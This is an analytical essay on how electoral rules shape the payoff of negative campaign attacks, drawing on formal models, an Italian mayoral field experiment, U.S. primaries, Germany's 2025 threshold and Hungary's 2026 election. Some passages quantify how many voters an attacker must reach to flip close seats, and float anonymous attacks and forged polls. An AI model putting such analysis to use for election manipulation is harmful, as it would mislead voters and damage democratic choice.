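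The result holds only if the third candidate is strong. If candidate 3 has little chance, the race works like a two-candidate contest. If candidates 2 and 3 both trail a clear leader, usually one attacks while the other stays positive, and if they are far enough behind, both attack. Desposato adds that real campaigns send hundreds of messages, which gives trailing candidates easy opportunities to coordinate. He had also heard of second-placed candidates paying a candidate with no real chance to attack the leader for them.

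In Desposato's model, attacking costs no money, but it uses up the candidate's only message. Cheap AI production weakens this constraint. Suppose three equal candidates all praise themselves, and candidate 2 also attacks candidate 1. With Desposato's values, candidate 2's chance of winning falls slightly, from 33% to about 31%, because the backlash helps candidate 3. If the attack were untraceable and caused no backlash, candidate 2's chance would be about 43%. In this example, the extra message makes an attack worthwhile only if candidate 2 can hide its source.

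#### Lists and run-offs

In this model, most useful attacks are made across the line between winning and losing a seat. Plurality has only one such line, while open-list proportional representation has one between parties and another inside each party, so it can set party colleagues against each other.

Desposato illustrates this with an invented election for four seats. Party Z has 40 votes and wins two seats, which go to Cesar with 18 personal votes and Marta with 8. Trinidade, also from Party Z, has 7 and just misses out. If an attack on Marta moved a single vote to Trinidade, Trinidade would take her seat, and the party would still have 40 votes. Any votes that went to Cesar would not hurt Trinidade, because Cesar would win a seat anyway. Eudoro, a rival from Party Y, has a reason to attack Cesar. Party Y has 37 votes and one seat. If two of Cesar's votes moved to Y, Y would lead Z by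 39 to 38, and the common seat formulas would move Z's second seat to Y.

Attacking a candidate from the same party is risky when the party's own seats are in doubt, because voters may leave the party altogether. In a simulated contest for two seats, the weaker candidates therefore attacked the other party's leading candidate. They attacked their own party's leading candidate only when campaign effects were a quarter as large, which made each party almost certain of one seat. Strong parties may also forbid attacks on fellow candidates.

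Having too many candidates also discourages attacks. In a later article, Desposato (2011) imagines 100 candidates competing for 20 seats. A candidate who attacks a rival bears all the backlash, while everybody else shares the benefit. When hundreds of candidates ran for the local legislature of Brasília in 2006, he found no case of one attacking another.

With closed lists, parties rather than individual candidates choose the messages. Desposato assumes that, when no party expects a majority, each tries to win as many votes as possible to strengthen its position in coalition talks. Under this assumption, all-positive campaigning was the only stable outcome in every case he examined with more than two parties. His formula for vote shares shows why in an example where the parties start out equal and one sends a message with average effects while the others stay silent.

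| Number of parties | Share before the message | Share after praise | Share after an attack on one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 33% | 45% | 36% |
| 4 | 25% | 35% | 25% |

Praise helps a party against all its rivals at once, while an attack weakens only one of them. With four parties, the backlash cancels the small gain from the attack. But this depends on what parties want. Desposato argues in the 2011 article that if the largest party gets to form the government, the top two have much the same reasons to attack each other as two candidates in a plurality election.

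He found that campaigns for two-round elections should look almost the same as those for plurality. In his model, damage from the first round carries over to the second, and supporters of eliminated candidates can move to anyone. They judge the remaining candidates by valence, like everyone else, and hold no special grudge against whoever attacked their favourite. The model therefore leaves out the main reason an attacker might lose transfers.

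Nakaguma and Souza's *Electoral Campaign Attacks* (2022) reaches a different result. Its candidates compete for the two places in the run-off, and the third-placed candidate is the most aggressive. If the leader is far enough ahead, the second and third candidates may prefer to attack each other rather than the leader. The results differ largely because the other model rewards candidates for winning the office rather than for reaching the run-off.

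### One attack under different rules

An invented race shows how the same attack can help the attacker under one electoral rule and fail under another. Candidate A has 40% of first choices, B has 36% and C has 24%. B attacks A, who loses 6 points, 3 to B and 3 to C. Backlash then moves 1 point from B to C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 40 | 36 | 24 |
| Leaving the target | −6 | +3 | +3 |
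| Backlash | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| After the attack | 34 | 38 | 28 |

Under plurality, the attack turns B's 4-point deficit into a 4-point win. C gains twice as many votes as B, but this doesn't hurt B because C is still last. If the backlash had been 4 points instead of 1, the result would have been 34 for A, 35 for B and 31 for C, so B would have won the seat with fewer votes than at the start. The result also depends on the starting standings. If the race had begun with A on 35, B on 33 and C on 32, the original attack would have left A with 29, B with 35 and C with 36, and C would have won.

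With ranked-choice voting, C is still last after the attack, so C's ballots pass to A or B. B needs 12 more points to reach 50, which is about 43% of C's 28. Suppose 60% of C's supporters ranked B above A before the attack. B would then have won without attacking, by 50.4 to 49.6. If the share stays at 60%, the attack widens B's win to 54.8 to 45.2. But if it falls to 40% because C's supporters disliked the attack, B loses by 49.2 to 50.8.

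That would require a real shift in preferences among C's original supporters. Four of C's 28 points are new, 3 from voters who left A and 1 from voters who left B in annoyance. Even if all four points went to A, B would still win by 52.4 to 47.6 as long as 60% of the original 24 still preferred B to A. B loses only if that share falls below half. The same arithmetic applies to a two-round election, though B would have time to win people back before the second vote.

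Now suppose that an outside group makes the attack and nobody blames B for it. B keeps the point it would have lost to backlash, so the first choices are 34 for A, 39 for B and 27 for C. If 60% of C's supporters prefer B to A, B wins by 55.2 to 44.8. If C's supporters blamed B and only 40% preferred B, A would win by 50.2 to 49.8, even with the same first choices. In this example, the outside group helps B mainly by protecting its transfers from C's supporters.

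| Rule | Without the attack | With the attack | What B gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A wins, 40 to 36 | B wins, 38 to 34 | The seat |
| Ranked choice, B keeps 60% of C's ballots | B wins, 50.4 to 49.6 | B wins, 54.8 to 45.2 | A safer margin |
| Ranked choice, B's share falls to 40% | B wins, 50.4 to 49.6 | A wins, 50.8 to 49.2 | B loses the seat |
| Ranked choice, outside group, B keeps 60% | B wins, 50.4 to 49.6 | B wins, 55.2 to 44.8 | A safer margin |
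| Proportional, 100 seats | B has 36 seats | B has 38 seats | About 2 seats |

Under proportional representation, A, B and C are parties. B gains about 2 seats, C gains 4 and A loses 6. Any two parties together have a majority both before and after the attack, so the extra seats hardly improve B's bargaining position. B becomes the largest party, which may give it the first chance to form a government. But if A now refuses to work with B, B can only govern with C, so C can ask for more.

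The 3 points, the 1 point and the 60% are all assumptions, used only to illustrate the calculation. An attack that took 6 points from its target would be unusually effective.

### When attacks cost nothing

Most attacks have much smaller effects, and whether they are worth making depends on what they cost. Nakaguma and Souza put this cost directly into their model. Each candidate has some initial support, *s*, and an attack takes a fraction of the target's support. With two candidates the attacker receives all of it, and with three the target's two rivals share it equally, whoever attacked. Candidate *i*'s chance of winning is

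p_i = exp(s_i) ÷ [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3)],

and a candidate attacks if this chance rises by at least the cost. In one of their simulations, the initial levels of support are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and an attack takes a tenth of the target's support. If the second-placed candidate attacks the leader, the new levels are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.22. The attacker's chance of winning goes from 33.2% to 33.9%, a gain of about 0.72 percentage points before rounding. The gains from the other attacks are just as small.

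| Attack | Plurality: added chance of winning | Two rounds: added chance of reaching the second round |
|---|---|---|
| First attacks second | 0.54 points | 0.57 points |
| First attacks third | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Second attacks first | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Second attacks third | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Third attacks first | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Third attacks second | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Suppose that winning under plurality is worth $1 million to each campaign. The best attack is then worth about $7,200 to the second-placed candidate, $6,500 to the third and $5,400 to the leader. If an attack costs $10,000, nobody attacks. At $7,000 only the second-placed candidate attacks, at $6,000 the third joins in, and below about $5,400 all three attack. When the cost falls to zero, every gain in the table becomes worth taking. In this version each candidate may attack only one opponent, so each attacks their strongest opponent.

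The two columns are not directly comparable because reaching a run-off is worth less than winning the office. If it is worth half as much, the third candidate's 0.83 points are worth about as much as 0.42 points under plurality. Nakaguma and Souza's conclusion that run-offs can make all three candidates more aggressive depends partly on treating the two prizes as equal.

In Nakaguma and Souza's model, a strong third candidate makes the leading two less willing to attack each other, because the third picks up half of what the target loses. This effect, which they call dilution, only shrinks the gain from attacking, so it can stop an attack that costs money but not a free one. Backlash can turn the gain into a loss. In Desposato's race between three equal candidates, even a free extra attack lowered the attacker's chance of winning from 33% to 31%. As AI makes attacks cheaper, a rule that only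 shrinks the attacker's gain will therefore deter fewer of them, whereas a rule that makes the payoff negative before costs can deter even free attacks.

The effects of small attacks may also add up. If effects in the race between A, B and C were a tenth as large, A would lose 0.6 points from each attack and B would gain 0.2 after backlash. Under plurality, one attack would narrow B's 4-point deficit by only 0.8, but five would bring B level with A and a sixth would put B ahead. A campaign that could not pay for six conventional ads might be able to make six with AI, although it would still have to get voters to see them, and later attacks may well have less effect than the first. Under ranked-choice voting, B was already winning, so each further attack would risk transfers from C's voters without gaining B a seat.

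Cheap production might also make attacks less risky. In Desposato's model, an attack takes 1 point of valence from the target on average, but the effect varies. If a campaign could make five versions with effects that varied in this way and knew which would work best, that version would take about 2.2 points on average. Real tests are less reliable, and some of the uncertainty comes from events rather than from the ad. Still, a leader who avoids attacks because they are risky would have less reason to do so if testing removed part of the risk.

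The effect of falling costs also appears outside elections. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models political elites who try to shape public opinion, and proves that they never move opinion less when persuasion becomes cheaper. That model does not measure how voters punish an attacker. Nakaguma and Souza include this backlash in an extension of their model, and show that their two-candidate results still hold if an attacker gains more support than it loses to backlash. If a leader with 60 points would take 4 of a rival's 40 by attacking, the backlash has to stay below 4 points, or below 2 if half of the voters who leave the rival stay at home.

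## What a shifted vote is worth under each rule

Even a free attack that causes no backlash is worthless if the votes it shifts don't change who holds power. Under every electoral rule, seats change in steps as votes shift, so a shifted vote matters only if it helps a candidate or party cross a step. The rules differ in how many steps they have, how far apart the steps are and how much changes at each.

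### Steps between votes and seats

In a single-member district where two candidates take nearly all the votes, extra votes change the result only if they take a candidate past half the vote. A candidate who rises from 30% to 35%, or from 60% to 65%, gains nothing. Under the Irish quota, a candidate is guaranteed a seat with just over 1/(M + 1) of the vote in a district with M seats. That threshold is just over 50% with one seat, 25% with three, 20% with four and 1% with 99.

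In a very large district, a one-point gain in a party's vote brings it about 1% of the seats. It hardly matters whether the party starts from 12% or 40%, or where in the country its new voters live. In a four-seat district, a one-point gain usually brings nothing and occasionally brings a quarter of the seats. Proportional representation in small districts therefore leaves attackers some marginal seats to target.

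A hypothetical parliament shows how much targeting matters under plurality. It has 400 districts with 100,000 voters each, and party A leads party B by less than two points in 20 of them. If one voter in a hundred switches from A to B everywhere, B takes those 20 seats, or 5% of the chamber. Under national proportional representation, the same shift would bring B four seats, or 1%. But to win the 20 seats under plurality, B needed at most 1,000 switched votes in each close district, or 20,000 of the 400,000. Under proportional representation, 20,000 votes are worth a fifth of a seat. If no district were close, the one-point shift would bring B nothing under plurality but still four seats under proportional representation.

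In a direct presidential election, the payoff again comes in a single step, because the whole office changes hands at the majority line. This is true even in a country such as Ireland that elects its parliament proportionally. But an attacker can't save effort by targeting particular districts, since each vote usually counts the same wherever it is cast. The United States is an exception because its states award their presidential electors separately.

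### Three House districts in 2024

Republicans won the U.S. House in 2024 by 220 seats to 215, according to the Washington Examiner's *The 10 congressional races in history with the slimmest margins of victory* (2024). Three more seats would have given the Democrats a majority of 218. Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election* takes its title from the combined margin of the three closest Republican wins: Iowa's 1st district (799 votes), Colorado's 8th (2,448) and Pennsylvania's 7th (4,062).

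Even fewer people would have had to change their minds, because a voter who switches takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the loser. A total of 3,657 switches would have reversed all three results, with 400 in Iowa, 1,225 in Colorado and 2,032 in Pennsylvania. The Democrats would also have had to hold their own narrow wins. They took California's 13th district by 187 votes, and 94 switches would have kept it Republican.

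Nobody could have identified those 3,657 people, or even the three districts, with certainty before the election. An attacker would have had to spread the effort over a longer list of competitive seats, and most of it would have been wasted. Observers' ratings would have been a good guide in 2024, though, because they had placed all of that year's closest races among the most competitive, according to Inside Elections. Some seats also stay close from one election to the next. The Iowa seat, which then had a different number, was decided by six votes in 2020.

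### Germany's 5% line

Germany distributes its 630 parliamentary seats in proportion to party votes, but generally only to parties that reach 5%. In February 2025 the BSW, a new party founded by Sahra Wagenknecht, received 2,472,947 votes, or 4.981%. It fell 9,529 votes short, according to the Bundestag election review committee's *Zweite Beschlussempfehlung des Wahlprüfungsausschusses* (2025). Corrections between the provisional and final counts had added 4,277 votes to the party's total. The BSW asked for a full recount, which the Constitutional Court unanimously refused in November 2026, as Rath (2026) reports in *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt*.

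The conservative CDU and CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) together won 328 seats, 12 more than the 316 they needed for a majority, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025). If the BSW had reached 5%, it would have received about 34 seats and every other party's share would have shrunk. The three governing parties would have dropped to about 310 seats, six short of a majority. Rath likewise concludes that they have a majority only because the BSW did not enter parliament.

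A German seat normally takes about 68,000 votes, so 9,529 votes would be worth a seventh of a seat. At the threshold, they were worth 34 seats and possibly the government. Extra votes can be worth nothing to a party that stays just below the threshold. The liberal FDP finished on 4.3%, roughly 350,000 votes short, so a campaign that won it another 100,000 would have added no seats.

A threshold also means that someone attacking a party with 5.02% doesn't have to win over any of its voters. It is enough if they switch to a third party or stay home. But the attacker has to share the gain, because all the parties above the threshold divide the lost seats in proportion to their size. If an attack was what kept the BSW out, the CDU and CSU gained about 11 of the 34 seats from it and the far-right AfD about 8. There is no evidence that an attack did keep it out.

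Attackers may be able to exploit voters' fear of wasting a vote. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2026) reported in February that three small Hungarian parties were polling around the country's 5% threshold, and expected some opposition voters to move to the main challenger for fear that their party would miss it. Two of the three won only 1.1% and 0.8% in April. The polls may have been wrong, but the collapse suggests that an attacker might draw votes away from a small party without criticizing anyone's record, by forging a poll that puts the party on 3%.

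### Hungary's extra seats for the winner

Hungary fills 106 of its 199 seats by plurality in single-member districts and 93 from national party lists. In most mixed systems that link the two parts, votes for losing district candidates count again for their party's list, as compensation. Hungary also adds the winner's surplus, the votes the winner did not need. If three candidates receive 50, 30 and 20 votes, the winner needed only 31, so their parties carry 19, 30 and 20 votes over to the list count.

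This gives votes in safe districts some value. Suppose that one voter in the example switches from the winner to the runner-up, making it 49 to 31. The winner now needs 32 votes to win, so the surplus falls from 19 to 17, while the runner-up carries over 31 votes instead of 30. The winner keeps the seat, but the gap between the two parties in the list count changes by three votes. A voter who switches on the list ballot changes that gap by only two.

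Overall, the system favours whoever is ahead. OSW simulated the election beforehand and estimated that TISZA, the challenger led by Péter Magyar, would need a lead of about 3 points for a majority and about 17 for the two-thirds of seats that allow a party to change the constitution. Widening its lead from 3 points to 17 would give TISZA 33 more seats. Since each switched vote widens the lead by two, one voter in a hundred switching from the governing party, Fidesz, to TISZA would give TISZA nearly five more seats, compared with two under purely proportional rules. Fidesz could have kept its majority with a near tie or even slightly fewer votes than TISZA, partly because of how it had drawn the districts.

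The election on 12 April 2026 was not close enough for those few points to matter.

| Party | List votes | District seats | List seats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TISZA | 53.2% | 96 | 45 | 141 |
| Fidesz–KDNP | 38.6% | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Mi Hazánk | 5.6% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

These official results come from a joint study by Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, and five civil society groups. TISZA passed the two-thirds mark of 133 seats with a lead of 14.6 points, less than the simulation required, mainly because of its district seats. It won six fewer list seats than the roughly 51 that a plain proportional split would have given it, because Fidesz carried over the votes of its 96 defeated district candidates. According to Hispán (2026), in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, a report for the Council of Europe, this compensation mechanism had repeatedly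 enlarged the biggest party's majority in earlier elections.

ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the election observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes multiple AI-generated videos by political actors in the campaign and the use of generative AI to discredit opponents. Political Capital attributes emotionally charged AI videos to Facebook pages linked to Fidesz and describes fake TikTok accounts connected to Russia that published AI videos.

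Fidesz politicians posted about twice as much on social media as their TISZA rivals, but TISZA's politicians reached two to three times as many people. We can't tell from the election result how the videos affected votes, since Hungary had also suffered years of high inflation and failing public services. The result does show that under an electoral system that strongly rewards the leading party, a party that is far behind gains little from attack campaigning. In a close race, the same few points would have decided who governed.

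### How many voters an attacker would have to reach

Estimating the audience an attack needs requires an effect size as well as the number of votes that must switch. The weaker of the two chatbots in the American election experiment moved the other side's supporters by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, of which about half a point would have lasted a month. The calculation below treats that half point as one in 200 of the target's supporters switching to the attacker. This is a guess, because a small move on a scale might not change a vote, and an ad that people half watch probably has less effect than a conversation. The last column uses a more generous rate of one in 50.

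| What the attacker wants | Votes that must switch | Target's supporters to reach, if 1 in 200 switches | If 1 in 50 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa's 1st district | 400 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Colorado's 8th district | 1,225 | 245,000 | 61,250 |
| Pennsylvania's 7th district | 2,032 | 406,400 | 101,600 |
| To push a German party under 5% from 9,529 votes above it | 9,530 | 1.9 million | 476,500 |
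| One German seat away from the threshold | about 68,000 | 13.6 million | 3.4 million |

Iowa's 1st district looks feasible even with the cautious figure. *Republicans Won The House But The Margin Is Not Certain Yet* reports an interim count of about 207,000 votes for the winner out of 413,000 for the two candidates, so the attacker would have had to reach 39% of the winner's supporters. An attacker who couldn't tell the two candidates' supporters apart would have had to reach about 160,000 voters to include enough of the winner's. If the persuaded voters stayed at home instead of switching, the audience needed in each of the three House districts would double.

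The attacker could not have flipped the other two districts at one in 200, because 245,000 people are more than the winner's entire vote in a district the size of Iowa's. So the fact that 3,657 votes decided the House does not mean a weak attack could have decided it. At one in 50, the attacker would have needed to reach about 183,000 of the winners' supporters across the three districts, which a well-funded campaign might manage.

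Exploiting the German threshold would take few votes but a large audience. At one shifted vote per 200 people reached, the attacker would have to reach 1.9 million of the party's 2.5 million supporters. Only one in 20 voters supports the party, so an untargeted message would have to reach 20 voters for each supporter. Cheap AI tailoring would help here only if the attacker also had data identifying the supporters. For an ordinary seat, the attacker would have to reach 13.6 million supporters of a rival party, nearly as many people as voted for the CDU and CSU together.

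A chatbot that 2% of the Iowa winner's supporters agreed to talk to would have to change one vote in every ten conversations.

### When the other side answers

The calculation so far assumes that nobody replies, but in close districts somebody almost certainly will. According to Inside Elections, outside groups spent $234 million on the ten closest House races of 2024, and nearly $14 million on the cheapest of them. In a district with 413,000 voters, $14 million is about $34 per voter, not counting what the candidates spent.

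Suppose an attack on the Iowa winner reaches 80,000 of the winner's supporters and switches 400 votes to the opponent. If the winner's side replies with an equally effective attack on 40,000 of the opponent's supporters, it gains 200 votes and keeps the seat by 399. If it matches the attack in full, the margin stays at 799 and both sides have spent their money for nothing. Neither can safely stop, because the side that stops first loses the seat. AI makes production cheaper for both, which leaves the advantage with whoever can pay for more airtime or already has the larger following, as TISZA had in Hungary.

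Replies probably cancel part of the gain in close seats, but the spending totals can't show how much, because they don't record whether the two sides reached the same voters or whether the later ads swayed anyone who had already seen dozens. An attack in the last two days before the vote may also go unanswered, however much money the other side has left.

Attackers may do better in seats that nobody expects to be close. According to Inside Elections, two of the five closest House races of 2022 had drawn little serious engagement, so an attack there would have met less resistance. No campaign could afford conventional ads in 60 long-shot districts on the chance that two would turn out close. AI makes producing those ads affordable, but not airing them.

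## How attacks help candidates who stay out of the fight

The audience estimates for Iowa and Germany assumed that voters who abandon the target of an attack move to the attacker. But they may move to a third serious candidate instead, as may voters whom the attack turns against the attacker. Economists call a candidate who gains from this spillover a free rider, because someone else paid for the ad and took the blame.

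Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, describe the process with a simple model. Three parties have the same policies. Each voter has a personal liking, s, for one of them, and all voters agree on each party's valence, or general quality, which a campaign can change. A supporter of party A stays as long as

s + valence of A ≥ the higher of the valences of B and C.

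Suppose parties A, B and C start with the same valence and 100 supporters each, whose liking for their party ranges evenly from 0 to 10. B then attacks A, which lowers A's valence by 2 and, through backlash, B's own by 1. A loses the 20 supporters whose liking is below 2, and B loses the 10 whose liking is below 1. All 30 go to C, whose valence hasn't changed. A ends with 80 votes, B with 90 and C with 130, so B is now ahead of A but further from winning than before the attack.

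Without C, the same attack would have won B the election by 110 to 90, because A's valence would still have fallen one point more than B's and 10 of A's supporters would have moved to B.

### A mayoral election in southern Italy

The three economists tested the idea in the 2015 election for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people. The centre-right mayor, Marco Galdi, faced a centre-left challenger and Armando Lamberti, a law professor who ran with three local lists. Lamberti let the researchers turn his door-to-door campaign into an experiment. They randomly assigned 18 of the town's 55 voting precincts to positive canvassing, 18 to negative canvassing and 19 to none. No other candidate canvassed door to door.

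In the three weeks before the vote, 20 young volunteers in Lamberti T-shirts asked residents what the next mayor should do and then delivered one of two messages. The positive one promised more dialogue, transparency and health services. According to the scripts that Galasso and colleagues published, the negative one criticised Galdi for reshuffling his cabinet nine times, for a €250 rise in annual taxes on an average household, and for the €1,000 a day in interest that the town was paying on an unused industrial plant. The scripts contained nothing about his private life, and many voters did not see the campaign as an attack. In a survey after the election, 35% of respondents from the negative precincts thought Lamberti had campaigned negatively, compared with 23% from the positive ones.

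| First-round vote share | No canvassing | Positive canvassing | Negative canvassing | Negative minus positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galdi (target) | 25.9% | 24.7% | 24.3% | −0.4 |
| Lamberti (attacker) | 15.6% | 15.1% | 14.3% | −0.8 |
| Centre-left challenger (uninvolved) | 28.0% | 27.6% | 31.3% | +3.7 |

Only the uninvolved challenger's gain is distinguishable from chance. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the precinct labels 1,000 times, about 3% of the reshuffles produced a gain that large. The gain was 2.7 points after they adjusted for how the precincts had voted in 2010, and 4.5 points in the precincts where volunteers had reached at least half of the streets. The uninvolved challenger did about as well in the uncanvassed precincts as in the positive ones, which helps to show that the gain came from the attack rather than from Lamberti's praise of himself.

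The effects on Galdi and Lamberti were not statistically significant, but 36 precincts are too few to rule out an effect. The margin of error around Lamberti's result runs from a loss of about 3.5 points to a gain of nearly 2. The two men's estimated losses add up to only 1.2 points, a third of the uninvolved challenger's 3.7-point gain. The rest came from minor candidates or from chance, so the true spillover may be smaller.

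### Were voters just backing the stronger challenger?

Lamberti finished a distant third and missed the run-off, so a resident whom the volunteers had turned against Galdi might have chosen the centre-left challenger as the person more likely to beat him. Galasso and colleagues accept that this kind of strategic voting could explain their result. In other elections, strategic voting would help the leading challenger, who may well be the attacker, whereas a dislike of attackers would help whoever stayed out of the fight.

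To remove the motive, the researchers invented an election. They asked 2,971 Italians to imagine that they had just moved to Castelgufo, a small tourist town about to choose a mayor by plurality. The candidates, played by actors on video, were married fathers in their forties with no national party, and respondents were told that polls gave them all similar chances. The mayor, Baldi, always presented his own plans, as did a challenger called Vanni. Another challenger, Landi, either presented his plans or blamed Baldi for splitting the town into lucky and forgotten citizens. Some respondents saw him make the attack calmly, and others saw him shout and pound the table. About half of the respondents saw a version without Vanni.

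| Vote share | Landi stays positive | Landi attacks calmly | Landi attacks aggressively |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Three candidates* | | | |
| Baldi (target) | 34.7% | 30% | 30.7% |
| Landi (attacker) | 29.4% | 17% | 14.9% |
| Vanni (uninvolved) | 35.9% | 53% | 54.4% |
| *Two candidates* | | | |
| Baldi (target) | 46% | 54% | 67.5% |
| Landi (attacker) | 54% | 46% | 32.5% |

Vanni gained 17.1 points from the calm attack without changing anything he said. Of these, 12.4 came from Landi and 4.7 from Baldi, whose loss was not statistically significant. Most of the spillover in Castelgufo was therefore backlash against Landi that moved voters to Vanni. If voters had not known who was behind the attack, Landi would probably have kept most of those 12.4 points and Vanni would have gained far less.

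In the two-candidate version, offended voters could only turn to the man under attack. Landi went from 8 points ahead to 8 points behind after a calm attack, and to 35 behind after an aggressive one. He still lost a larger share of his initial supporters when Vanni was also running. After the calm attack, he lost 42% of them in the three-way race and 15% in the two-way race. After the aggressive attack, he lost 49% and 40%. In the three-way race, the calm attack also reduced the share of respondents who expected him to do well as mayor from 34% to 19%, and raised the share who placed him at a political extreme from 9% to 21%.

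The Castelgufo survey shows that spillover can happen without strategic voting, but strategic voting may still have played a part in Cava. The survey is a poor guide to the size of the effect because respondents had no party loyalties, knew nothing about the candidates except a short description and a video, and could not abstain. Real voters have more information and loyalties to draw on, which may be why the gain in Cava was about a fifth as large.

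### Voters need somewhere acceptable to go

England holds plurality elections, but in 2015 most voters there could choose among five parties, and over 27% voted for one outside the two largest. In *Unintended Consequences of Negative Campaigning*, Walter and van der Eijk used a panel survey of 19,123 people to study how the parties' tone affected their support. Respondents rated each party's campaign from 1 (mostly criticism of others) to 5 (mostly its own policies), and after the election they rated the parties themselves from 0 to 10. With other influences held constant, a party whose campaign seemed wholly negative scored 0.86 points lower than one whose campaign seemed wholly positive.

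Walter and van der Eijk also found that voters rated their second-favourite party higher when it ran a more positive campaign than their favourite did. The increase was about 0.36 points for each step of difference in tone. That is small on a scale of ten, but it could decide the votes of the 14% of respondents who placed their top two parties within one point of each other. About half of English voters liked at least two parties almost equally, though rarely both the Conservatives and Labour. A Labour supporter who disliked Labour's attacks on the Conservatives would therefore be more likely to switch to a smaller party than to the Conservatives.

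This evidence is weaker than an experiment because it rests on how voters perceived the campaigns, and people who come to like a party less may start to see its campaign as nastier. The researchers reduced this problem by accounting for what the same people thought of the parties before the campaign. They did not know which party each attack was aimed at, so they could not measure how much the attacks hurt their targets.

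*The Fleeting Allure of Dark Campaigns* (2024) combines a survey of 18,790 voters with expert ratings of 175 parties' campaigns in the 2019 European Parliament elections in 27 countries. Voters who found another party at least as attractive were less likely to support a party that went negative than voters who liked the attacking party best. But the alternatives made little difference when the researchers compared whole parties or whole elections. A longer ballot doesn't by itself help parties that stay out of the fight, because the individual voter has to find one of them acceptable.

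### Attack ads in American primaries

If campaigns expect free riders to benefit, they should attack less in crowded races. Gandhi, Iorio and Urban tested this in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition* using American primaries, where the number of candidates varies while the institutions stay much the same. They combined records of television ads with the results of 416 contested primaries for the House, the Senate and governorships in 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2008. The table counts only candidates who won at least 10% of the vote. Its first column of percentages covers every ad that criticised an opponent, including those that also praised the sponsor.

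| Serious candidates | Ads containing an attack | Ads that did nothing but attack | Airings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 17% | 291,419 |
| 3 | 18% | 8% | 232,284 |
| 4 | 17% | 8% | 45,465 |
| 5 or more | 12% | close to 0% | 5,672 |

Ads in two-candidate races were more than twice as likely to contain an attack as ads in races with more candidates. The gap hardly changed when Gandhi and colleagues controlled for the office, the party, the presence of an incumbent and the time left before the vote. It also appeared in races with and without an incumbent.

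The drop in pure attacks from two-candidate to three-candidate races is solid, but their near-disappearance in the largest fields is much less certain because it comes from only eight House races. When the researchers counted only candidates who finished within 10 points of the winner, pure attacks made up 15% of ads in two-candidate races and 11% in races with five or more.

Party discipline could also explain the drop. Candidates in a primary belong to one party and may need each other later, and an attacker in a crowded field risks making more enemies. Gandhi and colleagues reasoned that if such a truce fully explained the drop, the first attack should end it, and crowded races should then look like two-candidate races. But after the first negative ad, the opponent responded with another in 51% of two-candidate races, while in three-candidate races either of the two opponents did so only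 21% of the time. This supports the free-rider explanation but does not rule out the truce, because a candidate nobody has attacked still has reasons to stay on good terms with the party.

The American figures are hard to reconcile with the Italian survey about the invented town of Castelgufo, where Landi lost even the two-candidate race by attacking. If attacks always worked that badly, campaigns with a single opponent would be unlikely to put them in 41% of their ads. Either the campaigns misjudge their voters, or attacks work better on people who already have views about the candidates than on survey respondents judging candidates in an invented town. The only finding common to the Italian survey and the American ads is that a third candidate makes attacking less attractive.

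### Would a new electoral rule have the same effect?

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a viable third party might reduce attack advertising in the United States. But the races they compare differ in the number of candidates, not in the electoral rule, and an electoral reform would have to meet several conditions to produce the same drop.

To change the payoff from attacks, a new electoral rule would have to bring more serious candidates into the same race. Even with ranked-choice voting, voters offended by an attack have almost no alternatives in a district where two candidates take 95% of the vote, while England had five parties under plurality. Voters would also have to be willing to switch candidates. That is easier in a primary, where the candidates share a party, than in a general election, where a loyal Republican may dislike an attack and still not consider anyone else. Direct evidence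 from other electoral rules is scarce, although a survey experiment in Ireland, where voters fill several seats at once, found that attacks hurt the attacker about as much as the target.

The third candidate's gain must also hurt the attacker, which happens only if the third candidate can use the extra votes to win or to bargain. Finally, campaigns would have to respond as they did between 2000 and 2008, when attacks were television ads that cost money to film.

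### Ways around the free rider

The invented electorate of 300 voters shows how an attacker could avoid the problem. In each row of the table, an attack lowers its target's valence by 2, and voters who like two parties equally split evenly between them. Backlash lowers an attacker's valence by 1, except in rows where nobody blames B.

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
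| B attacks A | 80 | 90 | 130 |
| B and C both attack A | 70 | 115 | 115 |
| B attacks A and nobody blames B | 80 | 110 | 110 |
| B attacks both A and C | 90 | 120 | 90 |

#### Sharing the work

B and C would both gain if they attacked A together, but each would rather leave the attack to the other and collect 130 votes. Desposato found the same problem in his model. B and C could agree that if the one who didn't attack wins, that candidate will reward the attacker. Galasso and colleagues give the example of offering the attacker the vice presidency, but they doubt that such deals would hold, because the winner can break the promise after the election. There is little sign that candidates in American primaries share the attacking. Both opponents answered the first attack with negative ads of their own in only about a tenth of the three-candidate races.

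#### Letting someone else take the blame

Backlash can't cost the election for a candidate who has no chance of winning. If such a candidate attacks A, B gains as much as it would from making an untraceable attack itself. In the table, B gains 10 votes when it avoids the blame, instead of losing 10.

But C also gains 10, so B is no closer to beating C. If A's former supporters leaned towards C, and 15 of the 20 went there, B would end up 10 votes behind C even though nobody blamed B. Spillover can therefore defeat the purpose of an anonymous attack, but only if the third candidate has a real chance of winning and the target's voters prefer that candidate to the attacker. AI makes both routes cheaper, since a candidate with no money and no chance of winning can now produce a polished attack, and so can someone who stays anonymous.

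#### Attacking everyone at once

A party can free-ride on an attack only if the attack doesn't target it. When B attacks both A and C, neither can free-ride, and B gains 20 votes. Gandhi and colleagues assumed that each ad attacks one opponent, and they found no ads that attacked every opponent in a sample they checked. With AI, a campaign could make a separate attack on each rival for little more than the cost of one.

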